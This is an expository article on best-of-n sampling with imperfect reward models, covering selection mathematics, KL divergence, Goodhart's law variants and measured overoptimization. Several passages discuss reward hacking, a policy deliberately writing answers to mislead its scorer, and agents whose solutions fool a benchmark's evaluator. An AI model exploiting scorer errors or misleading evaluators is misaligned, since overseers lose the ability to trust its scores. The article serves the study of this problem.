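# Best-of-n sampling, search budget and the exploitation of imperfect scores

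## Choosing outputs by an imperfect score

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. The model writes n answers to the same question, a second program scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), for example, a language model writes 100 solutions to each test problem. A second model, trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, ranks them, and the top-ranked solution is used as the answer.

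The user wants a correct solution, but the ranking model can only estimate whether a solution is correct. Sampling more solutions raises the chance that at least one is right, but also the chance that at least one is wrong in a way the ranking model mistakes for right. Much of the research on best-of-n is about which effect dominates as n grows.

### The parts of the procedure

The base policy is the model that writes the candidate answers, before any selection ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing outputs). True quality is what people want from an answer, such as correctness or usefulness. It is usually hard to measure, so selection relies on a proxy score, a number that is easier to compute.

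Often the proxy score comes from a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number r, and train it so that the gap between two scores predicts the annotators' choice:

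$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores predict that people choose A and B equally often, and a score 1 point higher for A predicts that they choose A about 73% of the time. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them, and a score of 7.2 means nothing by itself. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the candidates.

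A verifier is anything that judges correctness, such as a trained model, a suite of software tests or a program that checks mathematical proofs. Trained verifiers come in two designs, which *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step and combines the step scores. The two can give conflicting scores because a solution can contain a false step and still end on the right answer.

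The search budget is the number of candidates that a selection procedure generates and scores. For best-of-n, it is n. For procedures that select partway through an answer, the budget also includes unfinished candidates.

A good scorer matters a lot even at n = 5. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, compared selection methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out at a computer's command line, with five recorded attempts at each. All five attempts passed the benchmark's tests in 50 tasks and none did in 3, so the choice made a difference only in the other 36. In those 36, a language model that scored the written record of each attempt picked a passing one 24 times. A system that used the same language model and also ran checks on the files each attempt left behind picked a passing one 30 times. Over all 89 tasks, the first method had 74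 successes and the second had 80. A perfect selector would have had 86. This figure is called pass@5, the number (or share) of problems for which at least one of five samples is correct.

The record-reading scorer uses a method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), and its scores were very close together. On a scale from 0 to 1, 139 of the 180 attempts in the 36 mixed tasks scored between 0.45 and 0.55, and in 14 tasks the winner led by less than 0.02. The paper's own tests, on an earlier version of the benchmark, suggest that a correct answer is often in the pool and that finding it is the harder part. Across all systems on the public leaderboard, at least one attempt succeeded on 98.9% of tasks. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, the verifier scored the successful one higher 73% to 78% of the time, depending on its settings.

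### Four answers, then ten

An invented example shows how a larger pool of answers can hurt. Someone asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn, and the base policy writes ten answers. The third column shows the mark out of 10 that a botanist would give each answer, and the fourth shows a reward model's score, rescaled to the same range.

| Answer | Content | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
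| 1 | Correct but vague | 5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | Clear: green chlorophyll breaks down and uncovers yellow pigments | 8 | 7.6 |
| 3 | Mixes up the yellow and red pigments | 3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | Correct apart from a minor slip | 6 | 6.3 |
| 5 | Drifts off to evergreen trees | 2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | Short and correct | 7 | 5.9 |
| 7 | As clear as answer 2, and also explains red leaves | 9 | 7.4 |
| 8 | Restates the question | 1 | 1.8 |
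| 9 | Long and confident, with a false mechanism and made-up studies | 2 | 8.8 |
| 10 | Correct but rambling | 5 | 6.0 |

With the first four answers, the selector returns answer 2, which has the highest true quality of the four. With all ten, it returns answer 9, whose true quality is below the average of 4.8, so picking an answer at random would have done better on average.

The reward model in this example orders most pairs correctly and would do well on a test of average accuracy. But it makes one serious error, on answers like number 9, and best-of-n returns such an answer whenever the pool contains one, unless another answer scores higher. A larger budget makes it more likely that the pool contains one. If the base policy writes an answer like number 9 once in a thousand tries, a pool of four contains one about 0.4% of the time and a pool of a thousand about 63% of the time. Larger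 pools also contain more good answers, and some of those might outscore it, so one unlucky pool can't show that ten samples are worse than four on average.

### Goodhart's law

The general warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the law and Marilyn Strathern with spreading the new version.

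The term "Goodhart's law" covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates them by mechanism, and three of its forms matter most for best-of-n.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest and the hardest to avoid. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus random noise. An answer with a very high score is probably good, and its noise was probably also favourable, so its true quality tends to be lower than the score suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

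$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. The score overstates the improvement, but under these assumptions expected true quality still rises with the proxy score, so choosing the top-scoring answer is still right. In the table, this kind of error puts answer 2 slightly ahead of answer 7, and the user gets an answer that is one point worse.

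In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks quality over the ordinary range but not outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. For reward models, Gao and colleagues suggest the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and selection then favours padding. They suspect that extremal Goodhart caused most of the falls in quality in their experiments. Answer 9 is an example because detail and confidence usually accompany knowledge, but in that answer they don't.

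In adversarial Goodhart, another party learns what the score rewards and arranges to score well while pursuing its own, different aims. The standard example, possibly a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In best-of-n, the worry is that the base policy might write answers in order to mislead the scorer. High-scoring bad answers would then no longer be rare accidents, and estimates of their frequency based on a policy without such aims would no longer hold. Gao and colleagues left this form out in 2022 because they judged their GPT-3-era models too weak for it, and they warned that their results might break down once models became capable enough. Sun and colleagues report that some agents' solutions now fool the benchmark's own evaluator. This shows that even a test suite is only a proxy, but it doesn't prove intent, since an agent can exploit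 a gap in a test without aiming to mislead.

The fourth form, causal Goodhart, arises when someone acts on the world to raise the measure and so breaks its link with the goal. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that already exist, so this form is less of a concern here.

### Why the number of samples matters

The first reason is money, since sampling n answers costs roughly n times as much as sampling one, plus the cost of scoring them. But the base policy stays fixed, so there is nothing to train, and the samples can run in parallel. For these reasons, *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls best-of-n the default recipe for improving answers at the time of use.

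The gains can be large. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, choosing the best of 4 answers significantly increased human preference for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web. The best of 64 beat a version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because the model could browse many more websites over 64 attempts. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using a learned scoring model and compute equivalent to 256 independent samples. Anthropic did not offer that method in the model it released at the time.

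Researchers also like n because it determines exactly how much optimization has taken place. They measure this with KL divergence, which expresses in nats how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in this case how far the selected answers have moved from those the base policy writes unaided. For best-of-n, as long as no two answers tie, the divergence depends only on n, not on the question, the model or the quality of the scorer. It is about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 10 for n = 60,000. An experimenter can therefore increase optimization by a known amount and observe how true quality changes.

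Those figures also show that divergence grows slowly with the number of samples. Going from 64 samples to 60,000 takes over 900 times as much compute but only about triples the divergence. OpenAI considers this the main limitation of the method, which suits only small amounts of optimization. The slow growth might reassure anyone worried about exploiting a flawed score.

True quality can rise with n and then fall while the proxy score keeps climbing, a pattern called overoptimization. Gui and colleagues point out that this fall comes entirely from using more compute and disappears with less, though they found it rare on real sets of answers. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the risk counts against best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that under mild conditions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n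 achieves as high a win rate as any method can, where win rate is how often the selected answer beats a rival in a head-to-head comparison. They also say that best-of-n can still exploit the reward model's errors in the same setting.

### Edge instantiation

*Edge instantiation*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes an older worry about much stronger optimization. The hypothesis is that for most goals people might write down, the highest-scoring option is a strange extreme that nobody had in mind. Bill Hibbard once proposed giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the highest-scoring option would be to fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces.

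The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme, so the argument doesn't depend on bad luck or a vague instruction. More smiles can be made from the same matter if each is smaller, so maximizing a score that counts smiles and ignores size produces the smallest smiles possible. An option picked at random from everything that counts as a smile would probably be odd too, but it wouldn't be systematically extreme.

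Patching a flawed goal tends to move the problem somewhere else. Suppose a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because its goal counted more water as better. If its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build helpers that move the rest. If the goal is "at least four buckets", with no credit for more, it can still build helpers to raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. The owner could accept any plan that is good enough, but flooding the workshop is also good enough. A single maximizing step anywhere in the machine's planning could lead it to choose that plan.

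Best-of-n has this kind of maximizing step, since it takes the candidate with the highest score, but it chooses from a much smaller set than a true maximizer would. The argmax is the highest-scoring option among all possible options. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^940 possible answers of 200 tokens. A true maximizer would choose among all of them. Best-of-100 chooses among only 100, and the base policy wrote each one without regard to its score. If some bizarre text would get a perfect score but the base policy writes it once in a billion tries, the chance that it is among the 100 is about one in ten million. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and that optimizing too hard leads to outputs that are no longer typical. Quantilizers, which pick at random from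 the top fraction of a base distribution, build on the same idea.

On the other hand, a language model usually gives every text some probability, however small, so best-of-n with unlimited samples would eventually find the argmax. That makes sampling look like a weak form of argmax search, with n setting its strength. The leaf example also went wrong without a bizarre output, since answer 9 was an ordinary bad answer that the base policy sometimes writes.

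It is an open question whether best-of-n sampling has a weaker form of the maximizer's problem, which grows with n, or whether drawing every candidate from the base policy makes it a different and safer kind of procedure at any practical search budget.

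## How the number of samples changes what is selected

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so one calculation covers every question, model and scorer. Each answer has a score percentile u, the share of the base policy's answers that score lower, so an answer at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. If no two answers tie, a new answer's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because a tenth of all answers lie in the top tenth, a tenth in the next tenth, and so on. In terms of percentiles, best-of-n is therefore the same as drawing n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeping the largest.

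### The winner's percentile

The largest of n numbers is below t only if all n of them are. Each is below t with probability t, and the draws are independent, so

$$P(\text{winner's percentile} \le t) = t^n$$

With four samples, the winner comes from the bottom half of the base policy's answers only one time in sixteen. Differentiating gives the density, which is how thickly winners cluster around each percentile:

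$$p_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

Integrating u against this density gives the winner's mean percentile, n/(n+1), which is 0.8 for four samples and about 0.985 for 64. The same fraction is the chance that the winner outscores one more answer from the base policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give a counting argument for this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*: each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest, and n of them are in the selector's pool.

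Before selection, the density is 1 at every percentile, so $n u^{n-1}$ is also the density ratio, the factor by which selection makes an answer more or less likely. Its maximum is $n$, at the very top. With 64 samples, selection makes answers above roughly the 94th percentile more likely and all others less likely.

Best-of-n can multiply a text's probability by at most n, even when samples tie. Suppose the base policy often writes one particular text, which takes up all the score percentiles from a to b. The text's original probability is b − a, and best-of-n returns it with probability $b^n - a^n$, which is at most n(b − a) however high the text scores.

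### The KL divergence

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the selected answers. For best-of-n that logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. The first term is a constant. In the second, log u averages −1/n over the winners (integration by parts gives this in one line). Adding the two gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The logarithm of the density ratio can't exceed log n, and for large n its average sits about 1 nat below that ceiling.

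| Samples n | Winner's mean percentile | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 64 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 0.99998 | 60,000 | 10.0 |

Many papers used this formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is an upper bound. According to Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, it is exact if every answer has its own score and the scores are distributed continuously, so that no single score has positive probability. Language models break this condition because any text they produce has positive probability and can turn up twice. A single text then covers a range of percentiles, which can't be told apart from the text alone. Losing that information can make the distributions before and after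 selection more alike but never less, so the true divergence is at most the value the formula gives.

The true divergence can be much lower than the formula gives. If there are two equally likely possible answers, best-of-n returns the better one with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. Beirami and colleagues found the same problem with Google's Gemma 9B. On questions with little room for variety, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true divergence at about 20 samples.

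For long, open-ended answers, the formula's error is tiny. If no single text has probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 1,000 samples and no text more likely than one in a billion, this bound is about 0.002 nats.

When the highest-scoring answer is very rare, the true divergence can level off and then rise again as n grows. In one of Beirami and colleagues' constructed cases, there are five possible answers, and the highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The true divergence levels off near 1.4 nats because the selector soon returns the second-best answer almost every time. It starts to climb again only when n gets near 10,000 and the rare answer begins to appear. The formula rises smoothly throughout, so it doesn't show this plateau.

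### How close best-of-n comes to the best trade-off

Some other way of reweighting the base policy's answers might reach higher scores than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the reweighting that gives the highest win rate against the base policy at any given divergence. Win rate, unlike an average score, depends only on the order of the scores. The optimal density is proportional to $e^{cu}$, where u is an answer's score percentile under the base policy and the constant c sets how strongly the policy favours high percentiles.

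By their formulas, best-of-n falls short of the optimum at equal divergence by 0.9 percentage points for n = 2, 0.4 points for n = 4 and about 0.01 points for n = 16.

The gap is wider, though still modest, if the aim is a high average score. Mroueh proves a ceiling for scores whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No policy can raise the average score by more than

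$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

For normally distributed scores, best-of-4 raises the average by 1.03σ, compared with a maximum of 1.13σ for any method with the same KL divergence from the original distribution. Best-of-1,000 raises it by 3.24σ, compared with a maximum of 3.44σ at its divergence.

For a given KL divergence, the policy with the highest average score multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where r is the score and β sets the strength. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence has the same optimal policy. Best-of-n multiplies the probability by $u^{n-1}$, or $e^{(n-1)\log u}$, up to a constant. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that the two policies agree exactly only when the score is a multiple of log u plus a constant. Few reward models will have such scores, but the two policies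 can still be close. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that in simulations with random distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy stayed within 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000.

The two policies also provably converge as answers get longer, when n grows exponentially with length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this result from independent tokens to tokens that depend on the ones before them. For a 200-token answer and a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, n would be close to 500 million, so the simulations are better evidence about the budgets people use.

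Sriraman and Block's win-rate result holds up to a logarithmic factor. It does not extend to average reward, for which they find best-of-n suboptimal. They consider win rate the more natural goal in many practical settings, and note that average reward is a special case of win rate when answers are either right or wrong.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, qualify the near-optimality results by noting that how well best-of-n works depends critically on the reward model used for selection.

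### From percentiles to true quality

The quality curve Q(u) connects the score to what people want. It is the average true quality of the answers at score percentile u. With a perfect scorer Q never falls, and with a useless one it is flat. Write V(n) for the average true quality of the answer that best-of-n returns. To get V(n), take the average quality at each percentile and weight it by how often the winner comes from there:

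$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

Gui and colleagues base their analysis of best-of-n in *Whether or Where?* on this identity, which they take from earlier work. The scorer affects V(n) only through Q, which depends only on ranks, so changing the scores without changing their order does not change V(n).

The weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. For large n, the winner comes from the top 1/n of the base policy's answers about 63% of the time and from the top 3/n about 95% of the time. At n = 64, 47% of winners lie above the 99th percentile. Reward models are usually graded by their accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers, which mostly reflects parts of the curve that best-of-64 rarely selects from.

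A defect limited to the highest-scoring answers therefore has little effect when n is small. Gui and colleagues prove that if two quality curves differ only in the top fraction δ, their values of V(n) differ by at most nδ times the range of possible quality. If a scorer is badly wrong only about its top 1 in 10,000 answers, the error can lower V(100) by at most 1% of that range, but it could lower V(10,000) by more than half of it.

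Suppose quality rises steadily with the score up to the 95th percentile, so that Q(u) = u, and every answer above that point is worthless, so that Q(u) = 0. This scorer is good by ordinary standards: given two random answers, it puts them in the right order about 90% of the time. The integral works out as

$$V(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$$

| Samples n | Average true quality V(n) |
|---|---|
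| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.04 |

The selected answer's expected quality peaks at n = 4, and from n = 14 onwards it is worse than that of an answer picked at random. With 64 samples, the pool nearly always contains one of the worthless top-scoring answers, and the selector returns it. The winner's mean percentile by proxy score rises from 0.5 at n = 1 to 0.985 at n = 64, so the decline in quality can't be detected from the proxy score alone.

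### How often the quality curve can turn

In that example V(n) rises to a single peak and then keeps falling. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that this pattern is typical. If true quality is bounded and a higher n shifts weight smoothly towards higher percentiles, as it does in best-of-n, then V(n) either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

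The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates what it establishes. The paper lists four possible outcomes, and only two end in a fall: steady decline, and a rise followed by a fall. The other two are steady improvement, and a fall followed by a rise.

The theorem is also too broad as worded, because it puts no limit on the shape of Q. If answers are worth 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and again in the top 1 in 10,000, and 0 everywhere else, then V(n) is about 0.40 at n = 1, 0.60 at n = 3, 0.01 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 10,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The conclusion holds when Q changes direction at most once.

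Gui and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a more general statement, that V(n) never has more turns than Q. One more sample changes the outcome only if it outscores the current winner, and quality then changes by the difference in Q between the old winner's percentile and the new one's. The chance that the winner crosses a given percentile u is $u^n(1-u)$, because the first n answers must all lie below u and the new one above it. The value of an extra sample is therefore the sum of all the rises and falls in Q, each weighted by $u^n(1-u)$.

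In the example with the worthless top 5%, adding a second sample gains 0.165 from the rising part of Q and loses 0.045 to the drop at 0.95. Adding a fifth gains only 0.032 and loses 0.039, so it makes the result worse on average.

Each increase of n by 1 multiplies the weight on a change in Q at percentile u by u, so the drop at 0.95 keeps 95% of its weight while a rise at 0.5 keeps only half. Because this always shifts the balance towards higher percentiles, once the falls near the top outweigh the rises below them, they do so for every larger n. If Q has a single peak, the best n is therefore the one just before the first extra sample that fails to help. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing n, also relies on there being only one such turning point.

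For curves with more turns, Gui and colleagues use an argument modelled on Descartes' rule of signs, which limits how many positive roots a polynomial can have. V(n) can have fewer turns than Q, but not more. For instance, if Q(u) = u up to the median and 0 above it, Q rises and then drops, but V(n) falls from the start, going from 0.125 at n = 1 to 0.083 at n = 2.

So if quality falls as the budget grows, Q must fall somewhere, and whether Q falls depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes. The result also holds for averages over many questions, but the averaged Q can have several turns even when each question's own curve has just one. This can happen if quality peaks at a low percentile on easy questions and at a high percentile on hard ones. An overall curve with two peaks may therefore come from mixing two kinds of question.

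### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

Measuring V(n) by brute force would mean drawing fresh samples for every n. One pool of K answers is enough for all budgets up to K, provided someone has measured the true quality of each answer. Sort the pool by proxy score, from lowest to highest, and let $r_{(j)}$ be the true quality of the answer at rank j. Now imagine every possible group of n answers from the pool. The answer at rank j wins a group when it is in the group and the other n − 1 members all come from the j − 1 answers below it. Counting those groups gives

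$$\hat V(n) = \sum_{j=n}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{K}{n}}\; r_{(j)}$$

If answers tie, each takes the average quality of the tied group.

Sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the ten answers about autumn leaves have true qualities of 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 5, 6, 9, 8 and 2. There are 210 ways to choose four of them. If the answer with the highest proxy score is selected from each group, the overrated answer 9 (quality 2) is selected from all 84 groups that contain it, answer 2 (quality 8) from 56, answer 7 (quality 9) from 35, and lower-ranked answers from the other 35. The average quality of the selected answers is 5.4. The first four answers in the table were a lucky group, since the answer selected from them had a quality of 8.

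The estimate is 4.8 for one sample, 5.7 for two or three, 5.4 for four, 5.0 for five and 2 for all ten. The sorted qualities change direction three times and the estimated curve only once. This agrees with a version of the turning-point theorem that Gui and colleagues prove for finite pools, under which any turn in the estimated curve requires a matching turn in the sorted qualities. This relation holds exactly in the observed data, but the turns in both may still be due to chance.

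The estimate is noisiest at the largest budgets. A pool of 10 answers contains only one group of size n = 10, so the estimate at that budget depends on a single selected answer. Smaller budgets average over many groups, but the groups share members, so 210 overlapping groups carry much less information than 210 separate pools. Researchers reduce this noise by averaging over many questions. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and Khalaf and colleagues used a dataset with 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

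A pool of samples can't show what happens when n is larger than the pool. If the scorer's worst mistakes are among the highest-scoring 1 in 10,000 answers, a pool of 256 has about a 2.5% chance of containing any of them. The estimated curve could therefore rise up to n = 256 even if the true curve falls sharply by n = 10,000.

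## Measured quality as the number of samples grows

The theory doesn't predict where real quality curves start to fall, or whether they do so at budgets anyone would use. This has to be measured, and the earliest measurements relied on human judges.

### Human judges, 2020 and 2021

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) tested best-of-n on short summaries of Reddit posts, with n as high as 2,048. They sampled summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and kept the one that scored highest on a given metric. Labellers then compared it with the summary that the post's author had written. One metric was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The others were reward models trained on labellers' choices.

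ROUGE peaked sooner than any of the reward models, and at a much lower level of human preference. It also seemed to get worse faster after the peak. On ordinary pairs of summaries from the 1.3B model, ROUGE agreed with labellers 58% of the time, while two of the reward models agreed 66% and 71% of the time. So average accuracy did predict which kind of scorer would stand up better to selection, at least across a gap this wide. (The paper's best-known graph, in which human preference rises and then collapses, shows reinforcement learning and not best-of-n.)

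The reward models also had weaknesses. Stiennon and colleagues took good summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end. People don't post there for advice, but the 1.3B reward model scored the altered summaries higher about two times in three. The 6.7B model did so about one time in four. If the base policy sometimes adds such a line, a larger pool will contain more summaries with it.

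A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested 4, 16 and 64 samples on a harder task, answering open-ended questions with the help of a web browser. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, to answers by the people who had demonstrated the task 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time.

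The gain is much bigger by the reward model's own scores, with the best of 64 beating one more answer 98.5% of the time. Human judges often disagree with one another, so even a perfect selector would fall below 98.5%, but the reward model's error probably explains a good part of the gap between 98.5% and 68%.

Both experiments used reward models that had already been trained on best-of-n winners. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward models partly on human judgements of such winners, some of them picked from as many as 512 summaries. The training data for WebGPT's reward model also included many winners, and Nakano and colleagues suggest that this may have made the model harder to exploit by selection. They also trained a second reward model on a separate part of the data and found that it was good at predicting human preferences between selected and unselected answers.

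### A reward model in place of the judges

Human comparisons are expensive, and tracing a whole curve takes many of them. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a model, which they called the gold reward model. It was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for its instruction-following model InstructGPT, and they treated its score as true quality.

A 1.2B base policy generated answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of these answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Each proxy then selected answers by best-of-n, and the gold model scored the selected answers. On the gold scale, 0 is the base policy's average and 1 is one standard deviation above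 it.

The gold score rose with n and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. A simple formula fitted the gold score R:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so taking its square root makes d behave like an ordinary distance. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downward. Both depend on the proxy.

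The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

Substituting d = α/2β into the formula gives a maximum score of α²/4β. (One figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence at the maximum.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about 147 samples.

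| Samples n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, 60,000 samples give about the same quality as 4. But the curve is very flat near its peak, so any budget from 64 to 1,000 samples comes within 5% of the best result. The gain doesn't vanish until n is about 24 million.

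The peak budget is very sensitive to the coefficients because n grows roughly as the exponential of d². If β were 0.5, the peak would be at about 6 samples, and if β were 0.125, it would be at about 24 million. Raising β by just 10% moves the peak from 147 samples to about 73, and lowering it by 10% moves the peak to about 380. A fitted curve can therefore give a decent estimate of how much selection improves quality and still be far off on where the peak is.

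Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The curves they had fitted to the smaller budgets predicted the gold scores at the larger ones well. The proxy's own score rises roughly in a straight line against d, but it bends enough that no simple formula predicted it. They fitted a different formula to reinforcement learning, which needs more divergence than best-of-n both to improve quality and to reduce it.

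### Changing the scorer, the data and the base policy

Larger proxies did better. With the base policy and the data fixed, α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. β shrank as the proxy grew, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a steady gain in robustness. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that threshold, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, and selecting with them improved quality little. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons as small ones to pass the threshold, though the researchers mention that other results inside OpenAI contradict this.

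Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. The proxies' average test loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, while guessing gives 0.693. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave clearly better gold scores. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to selection, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

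The size of the base policy had little effect on how soon selection began to exploit the scorer's errors. The 6B policy began with better answers than the 1.2B policy and gained less from selection. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, which for best-of-n means almost the same n, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This comparison covers only two policies, so the result may not extend to much stronger ones.

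### How far to trust a synthetic gold standard

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it measures how far each proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want.

In an example from their appendix, the base policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a 12-million-parameter proxy picked the winning answers. With 10 samples, the winner was "A sponge", which is correct and got a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was an answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the wrong answer chosen from 30,000 samples higher than the correct one chosen from 10.

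The experiments can't detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies. There may be many such errors, since all of these models have the GPT-3 architecture and the proxies learned from the gold model's choices. That would make the measured falls in quality too small. But most of the proxies were tiny by today's standards, so the falls may be larger than a current reward model would produce. It is hard to say which effect is bigger. The main experiments also used a single set of instructions, although the researchers saw similar-looking curves on WebGPT's task.

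### An audit with checkable answers

Questions with checkable answers don't need a gold model, because true quality is whether the answer is correct. In October 2026 Gui and colleagues published an audit using such questions from PPE, a public dataset for testing reward models. PPE has about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, short Python programs, and following instructions in ways a program can check. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from one of four 2024 language models. They scored the answers with 13 reward models, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model.

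In 59 of the 65 pairs, the four top-scoring answers out of 32 were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the Python task.

| Reward model, on Python programs | Pairs ordered correctly | Best n | Loss at n = 32, compared with the best n (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
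| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |

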